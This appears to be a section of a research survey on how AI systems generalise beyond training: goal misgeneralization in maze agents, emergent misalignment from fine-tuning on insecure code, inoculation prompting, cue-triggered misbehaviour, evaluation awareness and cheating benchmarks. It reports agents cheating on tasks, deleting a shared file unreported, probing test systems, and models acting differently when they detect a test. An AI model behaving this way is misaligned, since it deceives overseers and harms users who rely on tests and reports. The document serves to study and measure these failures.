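An agent may also pursue one goal in some situations and a different goal in others. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), the cheese was always in a region at the top right of the maze during training. In new mazes, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner, and its choice was correlated with the distance between the cheese and the corner. Testing an agent at one distance may therefore reveal little about its behaviour at another.

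In the keys-and-chests game, an agent earns reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. Koch and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where every key was useful. They then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

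Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization covers all these cases. Besides the capability requirement, it includes a test for which goal a model is pursuing. A goal is "consistent" with a model's behaviour in a setting if the model does well at that goal there without further tuning. To count as goal misgeneralization, the behaviour in the new setting must be consistent with another goal but not with the intended one.

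In one example from Shah and colleagues, an agent moves around a grid with apples, monsters and shields. It gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point for each encounter with a monster, unless it has a shield, in which case it loses the shield and destroys the monster. The best strategy is to focus on shields while there are monsters, and then on apples. They trained an agent in 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present, and tested it in 200-step episodes. In the longer episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters but then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

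The short episodes contained evidence against the proxy goal, since apples earned points and shields alone never did. But an agent that always preferred shields still scored well, because situations without monsters were rare. The agent trained on short episodes collected more shields than one trained on long episodes, but fewer than an agent that always preferred them would have.

### Colour or shape

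Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then tested it in mazes containing a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Both objects were placed at random, so position could not explain the preference. Accounting only for sampling error, the 95% interval for that agent in similar mazes is about 82% to 94%. Langosco and colleagues observed the preference across several random seeds.

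Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in this test. The game shrinks each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, this made the line invisible about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. Suppose an agent has no colour preference, goes to whichever object it can see, and picks at random if it can see both or neither. It will choose the gem in

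50% + (80% − 50%)/2 = 65% of levels

The observed 89% is well above that, so poor visibility doesn't easily explain the whole preference, though it does weaken the result as evidence about colour.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore built simpler mazes in which both objects were always visible, and trained over 1,000 agents. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for random movement. Agents heading for one object stepped on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so the researchers counted choosing an object in 80% of levels as a full preference.

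Researchers trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed. When the agents were given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most strongly preferred the gem, as in the original experiment, and several had no preference. When the line was green instead of red, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem.

One proposed explanation is that the apparent preference for colour or shape may depend on an arbitrary choice of colour channel. The agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow is a combination of red and green. During training, it can therefore find the yellow line through either the red or the green channel. If it relies on the green channel, a green line looks just like the line it was trained on, and a yellow gem has the wrong shape. If it relies on the red channel, the gem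 shows up clearly and the green line does not.

On black backgrounds, agents split about evenly between a red line and a green line, although many had no strong preference. Their choices in this test accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred a yellow gem to a red line. This supports the colour-based explanation but leaves much of the variation unexplained. Another result counts against colour being the whole explanation. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where the line is visible only in the red channel. When offered a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued the gem. The researchers had expected the agents to choose the line and could not explain why half did not.

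These findings limit what one can infer from the consistency in the original experiment. The same 100 agents mostly agreed when the line was red and disagreed when it was green. The colours of the background textures may have hidden the difference, because the two tests gave much more similar results on black backgrounds. McCoy and colleagues' BERT models likewise differed sharply on only one kind of sentence. The number of seeds also matters. If five runs all agree, the 95% upper limit on the chance that a sixth will differ is still about 45%.

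### What 512 runs reveal about the next one

To look for rarer behaviour, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background, again changing only the seed. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects and recorded, for each pair, how often it chose the first object and how many steps it took. One highly capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line, and none of the other 511 did. Another did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue.

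The table shows what 512 runs can establish about another run of the same procedure.

| Possible result of the next run | Upper limit on its probability |
|---|---|
| A specified behaviour that none of the 512 agents showed | 0.6% (95% confidence) |
| A specified behaviour that one of the 512 agents showed | 0.9% (95% confidence) |
| A value outside the range of the 512 on one chosen measure | 0.4% |
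| A value outside that range on at least one of the 22 measures | 8.6% |

The limits in the last two rows follow from symmetry. Before training, each of the 513 agents is equally likely to have the lowest value on a given measure, so the chance that the last agent does is at most 1/513. The same holds for the highest value, so the chance that the last agent falls outside the range of the other 512 is at most 2/513, or 0.4%. The chance that it does so on at least one of the 22 measures is at most 44/513. Both limits apply to the chance averaged over all the sets of 512 runs that training could have produced.

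The 0.9% limit holds only if researchers specify the behaviour before looking at the results. Ramanauskas and Şimşek searched the results for oddities, and with 22 measures they were likely to find some. They would need new runs to estimate how often an agent prefers the white gem. If the true frequency is one in 512, a study would miss it 82% of the time with 100 runs and 98% of the time with ten.

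These limits don't apply to other training procedures or to untested pairs of objects. They also don't limit the harm an unusual agent might do. Choosing the wrong object in a maze is harmless, but a 0.9% probability may be far too high for a dangerous behaviour.

### Predicting choices from training history

If inductive bias follows regular patterns, a developer might be able to predict an agent's choices without first training many copies. Brown and Young tried this with 298 agents: the 108 described earlier and 190 more whose mazes contained a second, worthless object for at least part of training. They tested every agent on the same 276 pairs of objects.

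The 89.73% accuracy reported earlier came from scores fitted to an agent's own choices, so someone must train and test the agent before calculating the scores. The accuracy figure also excludes cases where the agent chose the two objects almost equally often.

Brown and Young's method for predicting preferences from training history is called latent policy gradients. It gives each object g a value V(g), which is the sum of a value for its colour and a value for its shape. In a maze with objects a and b, the predicted probability that the agent reaches a first is

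e^V(a) / (1 + e^V(a) + e^V(b))

The 1 in the denominator allows for the agent reaching neither object. The method then simulates how training changes the values. If training uses one goal g and continues until the values settle, the value of any object b becomes

new V(b) = old V(b) + [K(b, g)/K(g, g)] × [1/τ − old V(g)]

K measures how similarly the network treats two objects, and 1/τ is the value the goal reaches after training. Brown and Young estimated these quantities from the agents' choices, using one set of 57 numbers for all 298 agents.

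Suppose an agent trains on a red cross. With the published estimates, the red cross rises by 2.82, from −1.38 to 1.43. A blue cross rises by 63% as much, from −1.19 to 0.57, and a red diamond by 29% as much, from −1.76 to −0.94. In a maze with a blue cross and a red diamond, the method therefore predicts that the agent will reach the blue cross first 56% of the time, the red diamond first 12%, and neither 32%.

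The formula also explains why earlier goals persist. After training on a blue diamond, that object has a value of 1.43. Further training on a red cross lowers this only to about 1.17, because the network treats the two objects as almost unrelated. In Brown and Young's experiment, an agent trained in this order still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds.

If the first goal is a red diamond instead, the red cross has already gained value from its colour when the second stage begins. The second stage then raises its value by only about 1.5 instead of 2.8, so other crosses gain less too. Similarly, when the two goals shared a feature, the actual agents valued the second goal's new feature much less than they would have without the earlier training.

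To measure the method's accuracy, Brown and Young used the Kullback–Leibler divergence between observed frequencies p and predicted frequencies q:

Σ p log(p/q)

The sum covers the three possible outcomes, and a perfect prediction scores zero. The table gives the average over agents and pairs of objects.

| Prediction method | Fitted to all agents | Held-out training histories | Two goals, fitted on one goal | Extra object, fitted without one |
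|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| The same, ignoring the order of goals | 0.153 | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| The same, using only the last goal | 0.204 | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The method did almost as well on held-out training histories as on those used to fit it. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained on one goal, it also worked, though less accurately, on agents trained on two. Ignoring the earlier goal made predictions much worse, but ignoring the order of the goals made little difference overall.

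Excluding near-ties, Brown and Young's method correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often, in 87.71% of cases. Accuracy fell to 79.03% when they counted only the episodes in which the agent reached one of the two objects. Both figures come from the agents used to fit the method. Some of the error comes from assuming that each object has a fixed value, since even values fitted separately to each agent's own choices left an average divergence of 0.092.

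### When a regularity can replace a worst-case bound

A developer can reasonably rely on such a pattern when the new agent comes from the same training procedure, its training history and test situations resemble those already studied, and the developer cares about average performance. Accuracy on held-out training histories is then good evidence about the next agent. A worst-case bound from the training data would still be 0 to 1, but it ignores what is known about the procedure.

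The measured error rate still helps bound the overall error rate. Suppose the method picks the wrong object in 12.3% of familiar cases, and 10% of deployment cases differ from anything tested. If we assume nothing about those cases, the overall error rate is between 0.9 × 12.3% = 11.1% and 11.1% + 10% = 21.1%. This range may be narrow enough to help a developer decide which situations to test first, but not to certify an agent that must fail no more than once in 1,000 uses.

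The 298 agents and 276 pairs provide about 82,000 results, but results from the same agent are not independent. Even if the method had predicted every choice of all 298 agents correctly, the 95% upper limit on the chance that the next agent would break the pattern would be about 1%. That limit assumes that the next agent and its training history are a random draw from the same population.

Langosco and colleagues' agent appeared to follow colour, but shape usually mattered more than colour for Brown and Young's later agents. Both teams trained convolutional networks in mazes with the same kind of learning algorithm, so small changes in the setting might change which feature an agent follows. Someone who had predicted from the first experiment that the later agents would follow colour would often have been wrong.

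Latent policy gradients also cannot predict choices between objects with a new colour or shape until someone estimates how the network treats that feature. The predictions could fail if an object's value depended on a particular combination of colour and shape, or if training had more than two stages. Brown and Young tested only one network design and one learning algorithm.

They also trained each agent with only one seed. They argue that the many similar training histories partly make up for this, since a pattern that depended on one lucky seed would be unlikely to recur across them. This argument is reasonable for average behaviour but not for rare exceptions. If one run in 512 produced an agent with unusual preferences, there would be a 56% chance that none of the 298 agents had them.

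## Language models that agree in training and differ elsewhere

A language model has already learned from a huge body of text to imitate many kinds of writer before further training begins, whereas game-playing agents usually start with random behaviour. Further training can therefore change the model's behaviour just by making one kind of answer more common. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built models in which they could observe this.

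### Two policies in one model

One experiment put a label, A or B, in front of each multiple-choice question and used answers written for two invented characters. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B. Bob does the opposite. Each answer starts with the character's name, so a reader can tell which policy produced it. After fine-tuning on 1,500 of these answers, Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half.

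The researchers then used reinforcement learning on label A questions only. They rewarded correct answers and ignored the names. The table gives average accuracy over five runs, before and after this stage.

| Model | Label A (trained) | Label B (same kind of question) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.40 → 0.63 | 0.40 → 0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.38 → 0.79 | 0.39 → 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.31 → 0.65 | 0.35 → 0 |
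| Gemma 3 27B | 0.46 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0 |

The underlying questions were identical under both labels, so the model could still answer them. Its accuracy fell to zero under label B because it behaved like Alice, who refuses under that label. Its score of 0.63 was also close to the 0.65 that the original Gemma scored before any of this training. When the researchers trained on label B instead, the model behaved like Bob, and its accuracy under label A fell to zero.

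### How training chooses between policies

Barzdukas and colleagues explain the result with an idealised model that picks one of several fixed policies at random. Policy i has a score ηᵢ and a weight wᵢ, which is the probability of picking it:

wᵢ = e^ηᵢ / Σ e^ηⱼ

Let rᵢ be the policy's average reward in training, and R̄ the average over all policies, weighted by wᵢ. If training follows the gradient of R̄, each score changes at the rate

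dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ(rᵢ − R̄)

The first part of their Proposition 2.1 states that the weight of every policy that earns less reward than the best one shrinks to zero. Only training rewards appear in the equation, so a policy's behavior outside training does not affect whether its weight shrinks.

The second part covers policies that tie for the best reward. If one starts with more weight than another, the ratio of the larger weight to the smaller keeps growing, because wᵢ multiplies the rate of change and the heavier one therefore gains faster. More exactly, the difference between their values of e^(−η) stays constant while both values fall, so the ratio of the larger value to the smaller rises.

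Barzdukas and colleagues leave open whether the more common policy eventually takes all the weight, but in their idealised model it does. The changes in the scores η add up to zero, so the product of e^(−η) over all policies is constant. This value grows without limit for inferior policies, so it must shrink to zero for at least one of the best policies. The differences between the best policies' values are constant, so only the smallest value can shrink to zero, and that is the value for the best policy that started with the most weight.

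Suppose three policies start with weights of 50%, 30% and 20%. The first two always earn full reward and the third earns none. By the time the third has fallen to 1%, the first has 78% and the second 21%. Training reward is then 99% of the maximum, regardless of which of the first two behaves well off-support. How much the ratio between the first two changes depends on the algorithm. Under natural gradient ascent, a variant that rescales each update, they keep their original ratio of 5 to 3 and have about 62% and 37% when the third reaches 1%.

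In one of the experiments, the fine-tuning answers came from three policies. The first refused questions dated after 2024 and supplied 80% of the answers, the second refused those after 2025 and supplied 15%, and the third refused those after 2026 and supplied 5%. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to questions dated 2025, on which the second and third policies do equally well. The second policy, which had been three times as common as the third in the data, then produced 81% of answers, and the model still did poorly on questions dated 2026. Another round of training, on 2026 questions, raised the third policy's share to 96% of answers. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout because none of the three policies answered them.

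### What a constructed model can prove

These models are examples in which reward rises during reinforcement learning while accuracy on the same task falls to zero outside that training's support. Any sound bound on accuracy there must include zero if it is based only on the rewards. But label B was off-support only in the second stage, and anyone who had seen the fine-tuning data would have known that Alice refuses on that label.

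The experiments don't show how often ordinary training produces such a mixture, because the researchers built both policies into the model. The researchers did test whether the effect needs artificial labels or names. In one variant, the two kinds of input were unlabeled questions from two different benchmarks. Training on one benchmark reduced accuracy on the other from 36.5% to zero. In another variant, the policies differed in the language they reasoned in instead of in a name. Training on label B, with reward only for the final answer, raised the share of Chinese reasoning under label A from 40% to 95% and reduced accuracy under label A from 55% to 11%. Barzdukas and colleagues found it hard to make all these changes at once.

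The 27-billion-parameter result suggests that size alone does not prevent the failure. Leading models can often recognise evaluations, and this ability might serve as a natural equivalent of the labels. But applying the result to a model trained in the ordinary way requires evidence that the model contains suitable policies that nobody deliberately put there.

### Broad misalignment from narrow training

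Some of that evidence comes from a 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues, which Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) describe in *Conditional misalignment*. Betley's 2025 team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples in which the assistant always answered coding requests with insecure code, without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The team named this emergent misalignment. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that experts surveyed before publication found it highly unexpected.

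The best-known rate of misaligned answers, 20%, comes from eight questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the team that reported it chose those questions after seeing that they produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. Either figure shows that the behaviour occurs, but 6% is the fairer estimate for questions of this kind.

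The original experiment had two controls. In one, the assistant answered the same requests with secure code. In the other, it gave the same insecure code, but the user had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither control produced broad misalignment on the standard questions. The first shows that training on code was not enough to cause the change. The second suggests that insecure code was not enough either, and that it mattered whether the request gave an innocent reason for it.

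As with the ambiguous goals discussed earlier, the insecure-code examples fit both a narrow rule, "write insecure code when asked for code", and a broad one, "harm the user".

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect beyond code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight areas, including health, car maintenance and mathematics. Every set of bad advice caused broad misalignment, while the matching good advice did not. The misalignment also appeared in a version of GPT-4o without safety training and in reasoning models rewarded for bad answers.

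The results from more realistic data were milder. Models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks did not become broadly misaligned, but they did become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Fine-tuning on text written by people caused broad misalignment only when it left the model slightly incoherent or the model was already slightly misaligned. The stronger results therefore support claims about large models trained on consistently bad examples, but not about models trained on ordinary data.

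The effect also does not appear in every model. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, with two random seeds each, and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Only two, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned with both seeds. Three others did so with only one seed. Misalignment tended to increase with model size (a correlation of 0.67), but the models above 200 billion parameters account for most of that trend. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice affected all 12 models, perhaps because its subject is closer to that of the test questions about harm.

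The measured rates also change substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold, according to evidence cited in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). A rate from one study is therefore a poor predictor of the rate in another model, even when there is no doubt that the behaviour occurs.

### Why training reaches the broad rule

The main explanation is that the model already represents a malicious character, and fine-tuning only strengthens that representation. Wang and colleagues looked for it with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed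 them.

A second argument comes from reinforcement learning. A model might learn many details of a malicious character from thousands of written answers, but a reward is only a single number for each answer. Since rewarding bad advice also led to broad misalignment, Wang and colleagues conclude that the broad behaviour is "easy to specify". In the idealised mixture, the malicious character may start with more weight than a character that writes insecure code but is otherwise helpful. This is only an analogy, because fine-tuning can also change the policies themselves.

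Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature in an aligned model produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. The web documents most closely connected with these features included recurring stories about villains and domination.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to steer training towards the narrow rule by changing the learning rate schedule. They tested 29 schedules on one model and one dataset, and none improved behaviour on unrelated questions without raising the training loss. This is evidence of a strong inductive bias, though the schedule is only a small part of what a developer could change.

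Schreiber and Goldstein found that their models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. In five of the seven runs with misalignment, the researchers could stop training early enough to avoid it and still keep at least 90% of the coding skill. This is compatible with the previous finding, because training can keep lowering the loss after a model has nearly mastered the task. A model can therefore reach the narrow behaviour, but further training tends to move it past that point. With medical advice, misalignment appeared much earlier, and stopping in time always meant losing more than 10% of the skill.

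Some of the apparent changes may come from superficial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), misaligned models seemed to recover after only a few good examples, but this was mainly due to a difference in response length between the good and bad data. Once the researchers removed that difference, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. The cause of the broad change is still in dispute, so the persona account is a reasonable guide to which behaviours to test for, but not a reason to exclude other behaviours.

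### Changing the explanation and keeping the answers

Betley and colleagues' second control kept the answers the same and changed the reason for them. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a general method. During training, they add an instruction to the prompts that asks for an unwanted trait, and they remove that instruction when they test the model.

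In the simplest experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on answers to mathematics questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught it both habits. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often in capitals. When the instruction asked for capitals instead, it later answered in Spanish with almost no capitals. The training answers were the same in each case, so the instruction determined which habit the model carried over to new questions.

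Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising and so leaves less for training to change. Suppose the probability p that a model answers in Spanish is 1% by default and 80% when it is told to. The training loss on a Spanish answer, −log p, is then 4.6 without the instruction and 0.22 with it. If the model is simply choosing between two languages, training raises its score for Spanish in proportion to 1 − p, which falls from 0.99 to 0.20 when the instruction is added.

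They also tested the method on emergent misalignment. With the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in the training prompts, models trained on insecure code still learned to write it, but they rarely gave misaligned answers elsewhere. An instruction that described the insecure code also worked, but a placebo with almost the same wording and no mention of errors in the code did not.

A rival explanation is that the model learns to show the trait only when the instruction is present, whatever the instruction means. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues tested this in *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on "evil" answers. After training without any added instruction, the model's answers scored about 92 out of 100 for evil. They scored 32 when instructions that asked for evil were added during training. Adding random sentences or neutral instructions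 instead left 97% and 95% of the trait. Instructions that asked for evil also lowered the training loss, as Tan and colleagues' account predicts.

But the rival explanation is partly right. Changing the system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) at test time removed most of the remaining evil, so the model had tied some of the trait to its training context. Grant and colleagues repeated their main measurements on six traits and four models, which makes the result more general but doesn't establish how the method behaves in much larger models.

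### Behaviour that returns with a cue

If a model ties a trait to its training context, a test without that context may miss it. Dubiński and colleagues asked fine-tuned models the standard misalignment questions, then repeated them with cues that resembled the training data. For most of the models in the table, the cue was a request to format the answer as a Python string. For the model trained on requests with a legitimate purpose, the cue was wording about preparing a class.

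| Fine-tuning data | Model | Misaligned, standard questions | Misaligned, with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% insecure code, 10% ordinary chats | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% ordinary chats | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code for a legitimate purpose | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.4% |

When the requests gave an innocent reason for the code, GPT-4.1 still became misaligned, but only on prompts that resembled the training data. This changes how the original control should be interpreted. GPT-4o's misalignment rate with the same cue was only 0.3%, so the two models differ even when trained on identical data.

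Such cues are a gap in a developer's test coverage. Suppose a model gives misaligned answers to 0.4% of standard questions, and 2% of deployment prompts contain a cue that nobody tested. Without any assumption about how the model answers those prompts, its overall rate of misaligned answers could be anywhere from 0.39% to 2.39%. If the cue raises the rate to 25%, as for GPT-4o in the table, the overall rate is 0.89%, more than twice the rate on standard questions.

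Inoculated models have the same weakness. In one of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, the training data included 90 innocuous personal answers that matched Hitler's biography. GPT-4.1 then called itself Hitler in 31% of replies to questions in the same format. Training with an inoculation instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying largely removed this behaviour in nine of ten runs. Restoring the instruction at test time raised the rate to nearly 100%. Telling the model never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the behaviour back in many replies. Another loosely similar instruction produced a rate of 0% in some runs and 90% in others.

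*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar pattern for instructions built around an invented word. The misaligned behaviour depended more on the word's presence than on its meaning, and often appeared even when the instruction negated it. The strength of the effect also varied widely between seeds.

Other 2026 studies support the finding that inoculation changes what a model carries over to ordinary prompts. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small Qwen models exploited a loophole in nearly every task when their training prompts pointed to it, and almost never after the researchers removed that hint. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) confirms that standard inoculation can let unwanted behaviour appear under unrelated prompts. Leaving the instruction off a small set of clean examples reduced this substantially. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) replaces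 the written instruction with a learned token that users cannot type, which makes it harder for them to trigger the behaviour.

Most of these experiments fine-tune a model on answers written in advance, often by another model. Anthropic has used inoculation in production reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own answers and usually reasons before giving them. To get closer to that case, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false answers it had written itself under the inoculation instruction. When they restored the instruction in testing, 11.6% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. We can therefore reasonably expect production models trained this way to depend somewhat on cues, but we can't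 estimate the rate from these experiments.

Clean data can even strengthen a hidden behaviour, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*. They trained models on flawed examples that all shared a task and a cue. Alone, these examples had little effect on the models' behaviour in other tasks. When the researchers added clean examples of the same task without the cue, the models began to show the unwanted behaviour in other tasks whenever the cue was present.

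Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the flawed examples, the task and the cue always occur together, so the data cannot determine which of them goes with the unwanted behaviour. The model's inductive bias favours the task, so the behaviour stays within it. The clean examples contain the task without the behaviour, which makes the cue the better explanation. Because the cue can also appear in other tasks, the behaviour can too. Adding mismatched objects to the colour-and-shape data works the same way.

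The effect appeared in language models with four billion and eight billion parameters and in a small image classifier, so it does not depend on one kind of network. Its size in the largest models is unknown. Developers often check part of their training data by training a model on that part alone, but finding no harm this way does not show that the part will be harmless in the full mixture.

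## Testing, inspecting and observing a finished model

A finished model computes one fixed function, so each answer it gives rules out every function that would have answered differently (or makes those functions less probable, if the model picks its outputs at random). Nobody can check every input to a language model, so the conclusions testers can draw depend on how they chose the inputs.

### What a test score covers

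Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. One of its scores is the share of runs in which an AI agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest rate as 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and did not report it.

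A failed test is often more informative than a passed one, because one confirmed case of cheating rules out every function that never cheats, while a clean run rules out only the functions that would have cheated in that run.

An average also doesn't show how the failures are spread across scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%. An agent could get that score by cheating in about 4% of the runs of every scenario, or by cheating in every run of one scenario and hardly ever in the other 24. In the second case, repeating the same scenarios would add almost no information about how many other scenarios have the same effect. If the 25 were drawn at random from a larger collection, finding one such scenario would mean, with 95% confidence, that at most about 18% of the collection has that effect. If the agent never cheated in any of the 25, that upper limit would still be 11%.

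But Gray Swan's researchers write the scenarios themselves, so the scores apply to those 25 and, at most, to others the same people would write the same way. Suppose 30% of an agent's real tasks resemble the scenarios closely enough for its 0.8% rate to carry over. Based on the data alone, its overall cheating rate could then be anywhere from 0.24% to 70.24%, because the scenarios don't cover the other 70% of its tasks.

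The scores also depend on detecting the cheating. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses a language model to look for it in records of agents' work, and treats the measured rates as lower limits because this monitor may miss some cases. If a monitor catches 80% of cheating and never raises a false alarm, a measured rate of 8% means a true rate of 10%.

### Models that respond to signs of a test

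Drawing test questions at random from real use would solve the sampling problem, unless the model behaves differently when its input looks like a test. OpenAI reports that current models' awareness of being evaluated has affected the results of some alignment evaluations.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) treats this as an identification problem. A policy π(a | h, z) gives the probability that a model takes action a, given the preceding exchange h and a signal z. The model is evaluation-aware if z carries some information about whether the model is being tested and the model's actions depend on z. The signal could be a standard safety instruction or the typical format of an exam question, and the definition does not require the model to understand what it means.

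The theorem has three assumptions: testers observe behaviour in only a finite set of exchanges, some candidate policies respond to z, and two candidates agree in every tested exchange but differ in others. Under these assumptions, no test limited to those exchanges can tell the two candidates apart. The probability of any test record depends on what the testers ask and how the policy responds to each signal a test produces. Both are the same for the two policies, so their records have the same distribution, and repeating the test doesn't help.

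The result depends almost entirely on the last assumption. The proof would also hold for models that ignored z, and it doesn't establish that training produces such a pair or that a particular model belongs to one. Like the result on evaluation simulators, it limits what developers can claim but doesn't show that the bad case is likely. Evaluation awareness matters because it makes the assumption easier to satisfy. A model could answer the same question differently depending on the context, so testers who copy users' questions also have to copy the context in which they appear.

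Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent that has to cross a bridge over lava. Every test layout had blue guardrails, but only half of the deployment layouts did. A cautious agent always avoided the lava, while an opportunistic one took a risky shortcut when guardrails were scarce. In 100,000 test episodes each, the cautious agent failed 0.009% of the time and the opportunistic one 0.008%. In deployment, their failure rates were 0.024% and 48.381%. With half of the deployment layouts off-support, the no-assumption bound based on the opportunistic agent's test results is 0.004% to 50.004%, which includes its actual deployment failure rate.

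To show that a real language model can implement such a policy, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small Llama model to print one harmless label when its instructions announced a test and another when they announced deployment. The model printed the right label for every held-out request. When the instructions were reworded with the same meaning, it was right only 15.9% of the time and usually printed neither label. The switch depended on particular wording, not on a general ability to recognise tests. The demonstration proves that such models can exist, but this one was deliberately trained to behave this way.

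Santos-Grueiro also proves a more constructive result. Let V be the total variation distance between a model's actions in testing and in deployment, and let I be the mutual information between what the model observes and which of the two settings it is in. If the settings are equally likely,

V ≤ √(2I)

With natural logarithms, I is 0 when nothing distinguishes the settings and about 0.69 when the model can always tell them apart. If I is 0.005, any action can be at most 10 percentage points more common in deployment than in the test. Once I reaches 0.5, the limit on V is 100%, so it rules out nothing.

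Ordinary evaluations are well past that point. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 complete records of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. The model classified as evaluations at least 98.9% of the records from every group of standard evaluations and 5.38% of those from real use. These rates put I above 0.55 for every group.

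They then built tests from real conversations, and GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of them as evaluations, almost the same share as for real use. This is a large improvement, but it sets no upper limit on I, because a better detector might find cues that GPT-5.2 missed. Even perfectly realistic tests would not reveal everything. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and three co-authors proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can plant a hidden behaviour that no efficient tester can find by querying it.

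### The same weights in different settings

Developers often test a model with one set of instructions and tools, then customers add their own. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write the behaviour of a deployed system as

B = f(M, S, C)

M is the model's weights, S is the scaffold (the instructions, memory, tools and interface around the model), and C is the context, including the users, the kind of task and any human oversight. In one example, two clinics use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes on the model's first answer, while the other requires the model to ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before recommending anything. Tests of the weights alone cannot distinguish the two clinics.

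Putting a model in a new scaffold largely raises the off-support problem in another form. Instructions, search results and user messages are all inputs to the same fixed function, so a new scaffold can give the model inputs that nobody has tested. A filter that blocks some answers is different because it changes the system outside the model. Testing the model in a customer's actual setting can rule out functions that misbehave there, but the result may not transfer to the next customer.

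It may not transfer between models either. Vishwarupe and colleagues tested three leading models with four scaffolds and collected 180 transcripts. A scaffold that told the model to help users check its answers raised one model's score for such help to the maximum but had no measurable effect on another.

Changing a few sentences in a prompt can alter the measured rate of a behavior severalfold. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports tests of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The average cheating rate was 33.0% with the ordinary prompt and 8.5% with one that listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. For four models, however, an instruction against cheating increased it. The remaining cheating also shifted partly from searching the web for solutions to probing the test's own computer systems.

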